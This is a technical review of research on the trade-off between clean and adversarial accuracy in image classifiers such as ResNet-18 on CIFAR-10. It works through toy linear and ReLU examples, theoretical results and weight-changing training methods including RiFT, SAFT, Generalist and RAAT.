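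In adversarial training, the attacker's best move depends on the signs of the weights. While both are positive, the attacker moves the first point to (−0.8, 0.2) and the second to (0.8, −0.2). Each training step adds a multiple of (−0.8, 0.2) to the weights, so the first weight shrinks and the second grows. If the first weight becomes negative, the attacker reverses direction on that coordinate and training pushes the weight back up. The first weight therefore stays near zero while the second keeps growing, and the direction of the weight vector tends to (0, 1).

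| Direction of the weights | Clean margin | Most that an attacker can subtract | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), standard training | 5 | 5.4 | −0.4 |
| (0, 1), adversarial training | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both classifiers label the clean points correctly, but only the second is robust. The weights differ because of the training objective, as the argument requires. Even the scale-free measure of filter means differs, at 0.95 for (1, 2) and 0.71 for (0, 1). The robust classifier doesn't respond to the first input, yet it loses no clean accuracy. Lower sensitivity to an input reduces accuracy only if it changes some of the predicted labels.

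The robust region also lies entirely inside the accurate region. The directions that classify both clean points correctly span 180 degrees, and the robust ones fill a wedge of about 18 degrees within that half-plane, so most accurate classifiers are not robust. For any architecture, a network with 100% robust accuracy also classifies every clean picture correctly, because an attacker may choose to leave a picture unchanged.

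### A trade-off that the architecture does cause

In a second example, the architecture really cannot be both accurate and robust. The positive points are (−2, 0.1) and (2, 0.1), the negative point is (0, −0.1), and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5. The architecture is again a linear classifier, now with an offset b. It returns "positive" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero.

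Write p = 0.1w₂ + b and n = 0.1w₂ − b. The scores of the positive points are p − 2w₁ and p + 2w₁, and the score of the negative point is −n. A classifier that gets all three right must therefore satisfy

p > 2|w₁| and n > 0

Since p + n = 0.2w₂, the weight w₂ is positive, and p and n are each smaller than 0.2w₂. The margin is at most p + 2|w₁| for the positive points and n for the negative point, and both values are less than 0.4w₂. But the attacker can reduce every margin by 0.5 × (|w₁| + |w₂|), which is at least 0.5w₂. The attacker can therefore flip all three labels, so every fully accurate linear classifier has a robust accuracy of zero.

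A linear classifier can gain robust accuracy by misclassifying one point. The rule x₁ > 1 misclassifies (−2, 0.1) but classifies the other two points correctly under any allowed perturbation, so its clean and robust accuracies are both 2/3. No linear classifier has a higher robust accuracy, since one that was robust on all three points would also be accurate on all three.

Training on the logistic loss shows the same trade-off. Standard training moves the weights toward the direction (0, 1), which uses only the small second coordinate. The adversarial loss is lowest when both weights are zero and b = ln 2, so the classifier labels every point positive. Its clean and robust accuracies are then both 2/3, the same as for the rule x₁ > 1.

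A slightly larger architecture removes the trade-off. The rule |x₁| > 1 classifies all three points correctly, and no allowed perturbation can defeat it: the positive points stay at least 1.5 from zero along the first axis, and the negative point stays within 0.5. Two ReLU units can express this rule:

max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − 1 > 0

Standard and adversarial training produce different weights in both examples, but the architecture prevents the classifier from being both accurate and robust only in the second. A difference in weights therefore can't distinguish the two cases. The proof of the limit covers every possible w₁, w₂ and b, without relying on the weights that training finds.

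### Two sets of weights in one static network

The ReLU rule also casts doubt on the claim that a static network can't easily contain two groups of weights. One unit has a weight of 1 and affects the result only when x₁ is positive, while the other has a weight of −1 and affects it only when x₁ is negative. The weights are fixed, but different ones take effect for different inputs. Large ReLU networks do the same with many more units.

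A static network with twice as many channels could contain a standard network and a robust network side by side, so the need for two groups of weights doesn't by itself show that no static network can be both accurate and robust. The later layers would still have to combine the two networks' outputs usefully, and because of the extra channels, this example is only weak evidence about what an ordinary ResNet-18 can do.

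Two different sets of weights may also compute the same function, even in networks without batch normalisation. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) note that reordering the units of a two-layer ReLU network doesn't change its output, and neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number.

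### Robust networks that standard training misses

The linear examples are very small, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved a more general result for two-layer ReLU networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. On certain datasets, the architecture can express a network that is both accurate and highly robust on the training points, but standard training converges to one that is accurate and not robust.

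A simple case shows how this can happen. There are d inputs and d training points. Each point lies on its own axis at distance √d from the origin, and half have positive labels. Two networks each have one unit per training point. The unit for x_j has weights in the direction of x_j and an outgoing weight equal to the label y_j. The last two columns are for d = 10,000.

| Network | Weights of unit j | Offset | Output on training points | Length of perturbation |
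|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2x_j/d | −1 | 1 or −1, all correct | At least 50 to flip a label |
| Non-robust | x_j/d | 0 | 1 or −1, all correct | About 2.8 turns 1 into −1 |

In the robust network, the negative offsets keep every unit but one switched off at each training point, and a perturbation shorter than √d/2 can't switch on another. In the non-robust network, every unit except the correct one is exactly at the threshold, so an attacker can slightly raise the 5,000 units of the opposite class at once, and together they outweigh the correct unit.

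The filters of the two networks point in exactly the same directions. The networks differ only in their offsets and in the size of their weights, which are larger in the robust network. Orthogonality and every other statistic that ignores scale and offsets would be identical for both, so nobody could tell from the filters' patterns which network is robust.

Standard training favours small weights even without weight decay. Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. By a result of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, once every training point is on the correct side, the direction of the weights θ tends to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of this problem:

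minimise ½‖θ‖² such that y_i × N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point

Here N(x) is the network's output. For a linear classifier without an offset, solving this problem also maximizes the Euclidean distance between the boundary and the nearest training point. In a two-layer network, keeping the weights small and keeping the boundary far from the training points are different aims. For example, the non-robust network in the table reaches the same outputs with smaller weights and offsets.

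The general theorem assumes m training points of length √d that are nearly at right angles. If p is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them, m may be at most (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)). Each class must make up a fixed share of the data. Every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width, then has a perturbation of length at most proportional to √(d/m) that flips the label of every training point. The robust network, by contrast, needs at least m units and resists perturbations of length proportional to √d.

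Vardi and colleagues' proof starts from the first-order conditions, which make each unit's weights a weighted sum of training points. They show that the output on every training point is exactly 1 or −1. They then subtract a small multiple of the sum of all y_i × x_i from a positive point. The units that support the positive class do not raise the output, while the opposing units lower it by at least 2, so it falls from 1 to −1 or below. The same vector, with its sign flipped for negative points, works for every training point and for every network to which gradient flow might converge.

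The limit is only about √d random training points, ignoring a logarithmic factor. But when Vardi and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,000 inputs on up to d^1.5 random points, perturbations much shorter than √d still flipped the classification of every point on the margin, which included at least 92% of the data. Increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

These results show that trained weights don't, in general, reveal a limit on the architecture. Two-layer ReLU networks can be robust on such data, even though the ones found by standard training are not. The theorem does not show that a ResNet-18 can be both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10. It covers neither convolutions nor adversarial training, it limits the Euclidean length of a perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, and it concerns accuracy only on the training points.

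### New data and other activations

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test points. Its data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. A two-layer ReLU network with at least k units can classify nearly all new points correctly and resist perturbations of length up to √d/8. It uses one unit per cluster, with a negative offset that keeps the unit off for points from other clusters.

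Gradient flow also finds a network that is accurate on new points, if the training set has at least k × (ln d)² examples and the network learns to classify them all correctly. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) changes the network's prediction on nearly every point. The trained network behaves somewhat like a linear classifier that adds up evidence from all k directions, so an attacker can change its prediction by making a small change along each direction.

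This is closer to the question about images, because both accuracies now refer to new data. The same architecture can be both accurate and robust with some weights, but standard training finds weights that make it accurate and not robust. Adding units doesn't solve this, since the theorem on gradient flow holds for any number of them. However, the clusters must be few enough that even a linear rule can classify nearly all the data, which is much easier than classifying photographs.

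Min and Vidal changed the activation on similar data. Their unit computes

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p − 1)

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length one, a larger p multiplies the ReLU's output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a class has 50 clusters at right angles to one another, and a unit's w points towards their average. The cosine between w and each cluster centre is about 0.14, so p = 3 cuts the unit's response to each centre to 2% of the ReLU's. A larger p therefore encourages units to specialise in single clusters.

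With 100 clusters and centres of length one, a classifier based on the two class averages fails at perturbations of length about 0.1. A classifier with units for the separate clusters and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations up to about 0.7. Min and Vidal proved both results. They also conjectured that training produces the first classifier with ReLUs and the second with p of 3 or somewhat more, which a partial analysis and experiments supported. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, report that Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow produces robust networks when the networks use the new activation.

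An architecture can therefore affect robustness by limiting which functions its weights can express and by influencing which of those functions training finds. Frei and colleagues had already shown that ReLU networks with offsets can express a robust classifier for such data, so the new activation helps by guiding training. Likewise, an input-dependent network could outperform a static one because it is easier to train, rather than because of a limit on what the static network can express.

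How long a network is trained also matters. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with one input, two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. Standard gradient descent converges to the most robust decision threshold, 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

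The rate is slow because the threshold is (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the random start and the denominator grows only as fast as ln(t). A trained network can therefore be less robust than the network its training is converging to. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be at least as slow, but they proved the rate only for this tiny network.

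### Larger accuracy gaps with smaller differences in weights

If incompatible weights caused the trade-off, we would expect larger differences in weights to go with larger losses of accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper found the opposite. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, the divergence between slice patterns falls while the gap in clean accuracy grows.

The smaller perturbation budget on ImageNet might explain the smaller divergence, since the difference in weights is proportional to the budget in equation 8. But if Wei and colleagues are right, a smaller penalty should also reduce accuracy less. The difficulty of the task probably affects the accuracy gap more than the difference in weights does.

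These trends don't rule out the possibility that the architecture cannot be both accurate and robust. They concern slice patterns, whereas Wei and colleagues plotted filter means. An architecture could also impose a severe trade-off even if the two kinds of training produced similar weights.

### Evidence that would establish a limit

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, come closest to the kind of proof required for the claim. Their theorem covers every setting of the weights in a ReLU network of fixed size. On data they constructed, at least one setting classifies all the training and validation points correctly. But every setting, including any that adversarial training might find, fails on some of these points after an arbitrarily small perturbation. A network with other dimensions can be both accurate and stable on the same points.

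In the constructed data, the true label depends only on the first coordinate and alternates from one point to the next along that axis. The second coordinate is a tiny value δ for points with label 1 and zero for the others. A small network can be fully accurate by reading the second coordinate, but an attacker can remove δ without changing the true label. The network must then rely on the first coordinate.

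A ReLU network's output along a straight line of inputs consists of straight pieces. With one hidden layer of 10 units, there are at most 11 pieces, and each can cross the decision threshold at most once, so the predicted label can change at most 11 times. If 100 points along the line have alternating labels, the network gets at least 44 of them wrong, whatever its weights.

The theorem needs many points relative to the size of the network. To guarantee at least q failures, their number must exceed a constant times

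( q × (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × … )^(3/2)

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. For three hidden layers of 64 units and q = 1, this expression is about 144 million, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, but it is unlikely to apply to the networks that people use for CIFAR-10. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a network's dimensions must vary with the data. This is an argument for larger networks on larger datasets, not for filters that change with each picture.

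To prove Wei and colleagues' claim for a real architecture, someone would have to specify the data distribution and the budget, then show that no setting of the weights exceeds a certain combination of clean and robust accuracy. They would also have to show that some other classifier does exceed it, because on some distributions no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Such a proof is probably infeasible for a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights.

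Experiments could support a weaker claim. Researchers could train one static architecture with many different methods and check whether the best results level off at the same combinations of clean and robust accuracy. If they did, and an input-dependent network with the same number of weights, training data and computation did clearly better, a limit on the static architecture would become more plausible.

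Training the static network to copy the better network's outputs on clean and perturbed pictures would also be useful. If the copy matched the better network's accuracy on both kinds of picture, the static architecture would not be the limiting factor. If it fell short, the result would be ambiguous, because training might again have missed weights that work.

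## Raising accuracy or robustness by changing weights and keeping the architecture

Ordinary adversarial training does not find the best weights for an architecture. Researchers have raised the clean accuracy of networks such as ResNet-18 by up to about five points on CIFAR-10, without losing robust accuracy, by changing only the weights. The training method therefore causes part of the published accuracy gaps. The improved networks still classify fewer clean images correctly than standard networks do, and attacks still succeed on a large share of images.

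### Curves between trained networks

All the weights of a network together can be treated as one point in a space with one dimension per weight. Two trained networks with the same architecture are two such points. The straight line between them usually passes through networks that classify badly, but a curve can often avoid these. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used the curve

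w(t) = (1 − t)² × w₁ + 2t(1 − t) × θ + t² × w₂

The end points w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two trained networks, and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve between them. At t = 0.5, for example, the network's weights are one quarter w₁, one half θ and one quarter w₂. Each training step picks a random t between 0 and 1, computes the loss of the network with weights w(t), and adjusts θ to lower it.

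Zhao and colleagues used curves through weight space to connect three pairs of VGG networks, an older convolutional architecture, on CIFAR-10: two standard networks, two adversarially trained ones, and one of each. They trained the curves on clean images, then attacked nine networks along each curve using ten steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. The clean loss stayed low along every curve, but the robust loss peaked between the ends.

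Zhao and colleagues interpret the hill between the standard and the robust network as geometric evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. However, a hill also appeared between two robust networks trained for the same goal, so hills are not specific to a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Training a curve on clean pictures does not optimize it for robustness.

Curves trained on adversarial pictures fit their interpretation better. The hill disappeared between two robust networks and between two standard ones, but it remained between a standard and a robust network. Even this is weak evidence of a limit on the architecture. Any curve from a standard network starts at a high robust loss, and a hill on one simple curve doesn't rule out another path around it. A network that is both accurate and robust could also lie far from both ends, beyond the reach of these curves.

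Along the curves, the robust loss rose and fell with the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Zhao and colleagues explain this by assuming that all networks on a curve have the same clean loss at every input, and therefore the same input gradients. To second order, only the loss's curvature can then make their robust losses differ. The assumption is rough for the mixed pair, because the robust end has a higher clean loss. Still, the correlation is a further sign that the input gradient at the clean picture doesn't fully determine robustness.

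### Matching units before joining two robust networks

Some hills come from the arbitrary order of a network's units. Suppose that two networks both compute max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), but store their two units in opposite orders:

| Network | Unit 1: incoming weights, outgoing weight | Unit 2: incoming weights, outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), 1 | (0, 1), −1 |
| B | (0, 1), −1 | (1, 0), 1 |
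| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5), 0 | (0.5, 0.5), 0 |

The average returns zero for every input, although A and B compute the same function. If B's units are swapped before averaging, the average is identical to A.

Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, applied this swapping to real networks. They ran a sample of training pictures through both networks and computed how strongly each channel of one correlated with each channel of the other. In every layer, they then chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation and reordered the second network's channels to match, which leaves that network's output unchanged.

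They joined pairs of robust networks on CIFAR-100 with curves trained on adversarial images. Without matching, both clean and robust accuracy dropped along the curve. Matching made both drops much smaller and sometimes removed the drop in clean accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had found no loss barrier between robust networks on curves trained this way, even without matching, but they used an easier dataset and another architecture. Network size may also explain part of the difference, since Tatro and colleagues found that, among standard networks, matching helped small ones most.

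Some networks on the matched curves were better than the networks at both ends. Halfway along the curve for ResNet-32, a small 32-layer network, clean accuracy was 5.3 points higher than at the ends and robust accuracy under PGD was 1.3 points higher. Both accuracies also rose at the midpoint for TinyTen, a ten-layer network with 90,000 weights. The extra adversarial training involved in training a curve does not seem to explain these gains by itself, because the unmatched TinyTen curve had the same extra training and contained no network better than its ends. The results were less clear for GoogLeNet, a much larger network, whose curves overfitted the training pictures unless training stopped after about 20 passes.

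Tatro and colleagues show that ordinary adversarial training can miss better robust weights nearby. Their curves connected robust networks to other robust networks, so they did not test whether matching also removes the rise in loss between a standard and a robust network.

### Fine-tuning the layer that matters least for robustness

A robust network can also gain clean accuracy from a change to one layer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, call their method RiFT. It starts from an adversarially trained network and has three steps:

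1. For each layer, measure how much a small change to its weights can damage robustness.
2. Freeze all layers except the least sensitive one, and train that layer on clean pictures for ten passes through the data.
3. Mix the old and new weights, θ_α = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new, and choose the α that raises clean accuracy most while robust accuracy falls by no more than 0.1 points.

The sensitivity of layer i in the first step is

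max over Δ of R(θ with Δ added to layer i) − R(θ), where ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1 × ‖θ_i‖

Here R is the loss on adversarial pictures, θ_i are the layer's weights, and the double bars mean vector length. The limit on Δ is relative, so layers with large and small weights can be compared. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second of the network's four stages raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to a layer near the output raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points. That layer is in the last fifth of the network, where Gavrikov and Keuper found the largest differences between standard and robust slices on CIFAR-10.

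In theory, the sensitivity is an upper limit on the damage that fine-tuning can do within the same 10% range, but the practical calculation doesn't guarantee this. To save time, it computes the adversarial pictures once and doesn't update them when the weights change, so it can underestimate the damage. The fine-tuning step also doesn't enforce the 10% limit.

RiFT raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy under ten-step PGD went from 53.63% to 53.65%. Across three architectures, clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, while robust accuracy hardly changed.

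The choice of layer matters less than the sensitivities suggest:

| Part of ResNet-18 that was fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least sensitive layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Most sensitive layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |

Every version gained about two points of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the most sensitive layer lowered robust accuracy by only about one point, compared with 53 for the worst-case weight change, because training on clean images moves the weights in a far less harmful direction.

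The robust accuracies in these comparisons are less certain than the clean ones because PGD with ten steps is a weaker test than AutoAttack. Zhu and colleagues also chose both the original and the fine-tuned weights by their accuracy on the test pictures, which tends to make results look slightly better than they would on new data. A rise of 0.02 points in robust accuracy amounts to two of the 10,000 test pictures, which is too small to be meaningful. The two-point gain in clean accuracy is much larger than the variation between their three runs, which was below 0.2 points.

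RiFT's gains were smaller when the starting network had been trained with a better method. On CIFAR-10, it added only 0.33 points of clean accuracy to a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. It raised WideResNet-34-10 from 87.41% to 87.89%, whereas standard training of that architecture reaches about 95%. Zhu and colleagues overstate their result when they argue that RiFT contradicts the view that the best standard and the best robust classifiers rely on fundamentally different features, because their networks are not the best of either kind.

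RiFT fine-tuned one layer of ResNet-18 and raised clean accuracy by two points. It froze the second convolution layer, the one whose filter means Wei and colleagues plotted, so that layer's histogram is exactly the same before and after fine-tuning. The width of that histogram therefore can't determine a network's clean accuracy.

### Making a standard network robust by changing few weights

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, started from pretrained networks with no robustness and made them robust by changing a small share of the weights. Their method, SAFT, first runs adversarial training for one pass through the data and adds up each weight's absolute gradients. It then selects the 5% of weights with the largest totals, freezes the rest, and continues adversarial training.

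The gradients were concentrated in a small share of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient in the transformer ViT-B and 43.15% in ResNet-50. When Wang and colleagues trained the selected weights in ViT-B, clean accuracy was 82.55% and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 44.41%, compared with 52.32% and 11.92% when they trained a random 5%.

| ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Share of weights changed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
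|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 96.26% | 0% |
| Full adversarial training | 100% | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| SAFT | 3.6% | 82.55% | 41.61% |

SAFT searches only the main weight matrices of a transformer, so the weights it selects make up less than 5% of the total. It gained less than half a point of robust accuracy over full adversarial training and lost two and a half points of clean accuracy. Combined with TRADES, it instead raised clean accuracy from 86.24% to 87.00% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 41.38% to 41.04%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAFT doesn't eliminate the trade-off. Its main advantage is that training needs less memory.

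SAFT changed at most 3.6% of the individual weights in ViT-B, yet AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0% to 41.61%. A network can thus become robust without a broad change in the distribution of its weights. Clean accuracy fell by almost 14 points, however, so keeping most of a standard network's weights is not enough to preserve its accuracy. ViT-B has almost no convolutional filters, and these findings may not carry over to networks like ResNet-18.

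### Merging a standard and a robust learner

Fine-tuning starts after a network has been trained. Larger gains have come from changing the whole course of training. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) extend a method called Generalist, first published in 2023, which trains two networks with the same architecture side by side. One learns from clean pictures and the other from adversarial ones, each with its own learning rate and weight decay. After every step, the method updates a third set of weights:

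θ_merged ← 0.999 × θ_merged + 0.001 × ( γ × θ_robust + (1 − γ) × θ_standard )

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the robust learner. Each step contributes a thousandth, so the merged weights average roughly the last thousand steps. The two learners train separately for the first 75 of 120 passes through the data. After that, the method regularly copies the merged weights back into both learners, which keeps them close enough for their average to remain a good network. At the end it keeps only the merged network, which is no larger than a normal one.

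The table compares Generalist with plain PGD training, using results from the same study. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Clean, PGD training | Clean, Generalist | Robust, PGD training | Robust, Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 89.09% | 44.37% | 46.07% |
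| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32% | 91.03% | 46.11% | 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10% | 62.97% | 23.87% | 23.96% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.74% | 66.66% | 25.64% | 26.86% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 65.48% | 34.96% | 35.88% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose in every row. Training one network on the sum of the clean and adversarial losses did not raise both. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an equal mixture of the two losses gave 87.34% clean accuracy but only 40.06% robust accuracy. Training separately on the two tasks and merging the weights therefore produced a better network than training one set of weights on both tasks at once.

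Some of the reported gains may be overstated. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, plain PGD training gave the large WideResNet a lower clean accuracy than the smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that the baseline was poorly tuned. Averaging weights over many steps also helps without a standard learner. In a separate comparison, PGD training with weight averaging reached 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. In Generalist's own study, a method designed to resist several kinds of attack was more robust than Generalist on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with 48.32% AutoAttack accuracy and 82.00% clean accuracy.

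Wang and colleagues also prove that lowering each learner's error lowers a bound on the merged network's error. The proof assumes that the losses are convex in the weights, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. The example with the two reordered units shows that deep networks' losses aren't convex, so the evidence for Generalist is experimental.

### Weaker perturbations near the decision boundary

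In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the adversarial pictures instead. They first examined which training pictures need the full perturbation. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they identified "boundary" pictures, which the network classifies correctly but an attack can make it misclassify with a perturbation of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Reducing the perturbation of these pictures to a tenth, or removing it, had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of the other pictures greatly reduced robustness.

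Their method, RAAT, therefore gives boundary pictures a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also adds a second term to the loss. The training program makes two altered versions of a picture, x₁ and x₂, for example by cropping or mirroring it, and attacks each to get x₁′ and x₂′. The added term rewards the network when

f(λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′) ≈ λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

The output for a blend of the two adversarial pictures should equal the same blend of the outputs for the clean pictures. For very small perturbation budgets, Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this term that contains the network's second and higher derivatives but not its first. In their analysis, the term penalises curvature, which the gradient penalty in Wei and colleagues' theory leaves out. The derivation requires a perfectly smooth network, so it does not apply to networks with ReLUs.

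On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for plain PGD training. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.4 points. With WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 87.54%, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.96% to 51.76%. The gains are modest, but they directly suggest that ordinary adversarial training loses some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return.

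### Growing a ResNet-18 in stages

The order in which weights become available can also affect the result. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) began adversarial training with a narrow ResNet-18 whose eight blocks had a quarter of their usual internal width. It then widened the blocks by about 15% at a time, so that a block reached its normal width after ten steps. The outgoing weights of new channels start at zero, so widening doesn't change the network's output until further training adjusts those weights.

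In one version, the blocks grow in a fixed order until the network is an ordinary ResNet-18. A network trained at full width from the start has the same architecture, so any difference between the two must come from the weights. The loss in this version also includes a stabilising term that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The results are for CIFAR-10.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
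|---|---|---|
| PGD training at full width | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| With the stabilising term | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| With the stabilising term and growth | 82.51% | 56.52% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.8 points, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2. Most of the gain in robustness, 4.35 points, came from the stabilising term. Growth added about half a point and recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to the stabilising term. Ye and colleagues emphasise the effect of growth, but their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for stabilisation. They don't report the spread over repeated runs, and a gain of half a point could be due to variation between runs.

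The full GRAPE method chooses which block to widen next and produces a network whose blocks have unequal widths. This network reached 56.94% robust accuracy with about 21% fewer weights, but it no longer has the architecture of ResNet-18. None of these networks was tested with AutoAttack, so part of the gain could disappear under a stronger attack.

### How much of the gap better weights have closed

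The Generalist ResNet-18 reaches 89.09% clean and 46.07% robust accuracy, so plain PGD training can fall well short of what this architecture allows.

A standard ResNet-18 reaches about 94% on CIFAR-10, as Goldblum and colleagues found. Measured against that figure, the studies closed very different shares of the gap in clean accuracy:

| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Gain in clean accuracy | Gap to 94% before | Share of gap closed | Change in robust accuracy |
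|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 4.8 points | 9.7 points | About half | +1.7 (AutoAttack) |
| RiFT | 2.0 points | 12.5 points | About a sixth | 0.0 (PGD-10) |
| RAAT | 0.8 points | 11.1 points | About a fourteenth | +1.2 (AutoAttack) |
| Growth with stabilisation | −0.2 points | 11.3 points | None | +4.8 (PGD-20) |

Baseline accuracy varies between papers by almost as much as some methods improve it. Plain PGD training of ResNet-18 gave 84.32% clean and 44.37% AutoAttack accuracy in *Generalist++*, but 82.92% and 46.74% in *Robust Alignment*. Different training settings can thus trade one or two points of clean accuracy for robustness, or the reverse, so a gain of about one point could shrink against a better-tuned baseline. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the larger gains from Generalist.

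Robust accuracy is still low. AutoAttack succeeds on nearly half of the pictures that the Generalist ResNet-18 classifies correctly. Progress has also been slow. *Robust Alignment* compares 12 methods for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A 2020 method that trains against small changes to the weights reached 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best result in 2026, from a version of RAAT that also averages weights, was 82.76% and 51.65%, about one and a half points higher on each measure.

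This levelling-off could mean that the architecture is close to its limit. It could also mean that the 50,000 training pictures are the main constraint, or that all 12 methods share a weakness because they are all variants of adversarial training. Larger networks and extra data raise both accuracies further, but they change more than the weights of one architecture.

### Filter statistics of the improved networks

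None of these studies appears to report how the improved networks' filter means, near-zero slices or slice diversity changed. *GRAPE* uses the effective rank of each block's outputs, not of its filters. The concentration that SAFT relies on is a property of gradients.

The missing measurements would test Wei and colleagues' account directly. If a narrow distribution of filter means causes the loss of clean accuracy, networks that regain accuracy should have wider distributions, at least after correcting for weight scale. RiFT is already a counterexample for the second layer of ResNet-18, because it regained some accuracy without changing that layer. But the gain was small, and RiFT may have widened the distribution in the layer it did change.

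Generalist would be a harder test, because it combines the weights of a standard and a robust learner. Averages add up in a simple way, so if the two learners are merged once, each merged filter has the mean

mean(merged) = γ × mean(robust) + (1 − γ) × mean(standard)

Merging can narrow the histogram of filter means by itself. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the filter means have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the robust learner and 0.02 in the standard one. The merged standard deviation is 0.015 if the means of corresponding filters are perfectly correlated. If they are unrelated, it is about 0.011, nearly as narrow as in the robust learner. The ResNet-18 learners also had different weight decay, 0.0035 for the robust one and 0.0005 for the standard one, which affects the scale of their weights. A useful comparison would need the scale-free ratio for filter means in both learners and the merged network.

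## Limits set by the data, the number of examples and the network's size

A network can have low clean or robust accuracy for reasons unrelated to fixed filters. An attacker may be able to make two classes indistinguishable, the training set may contain too few examples, or the network may have too few weights. The trained weights don't show which of these is the cause. On CIFAR-10, a shortage of training images seems to explain much of the problem. A large static network trained with hundreds of millions of generated images reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

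### Data on which no classifier is both accurate and robust

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task that no classifier of any kind can solve both accurately and robustly. Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and it has two kinds of features:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
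- d weak features, each of which follows a normal distribution with mean η × y and standard deviation 1

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label for 99.9% of inputs. An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is wrong for 99.9% of inputs.

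Tsipras and colleagues proved a bound for every classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

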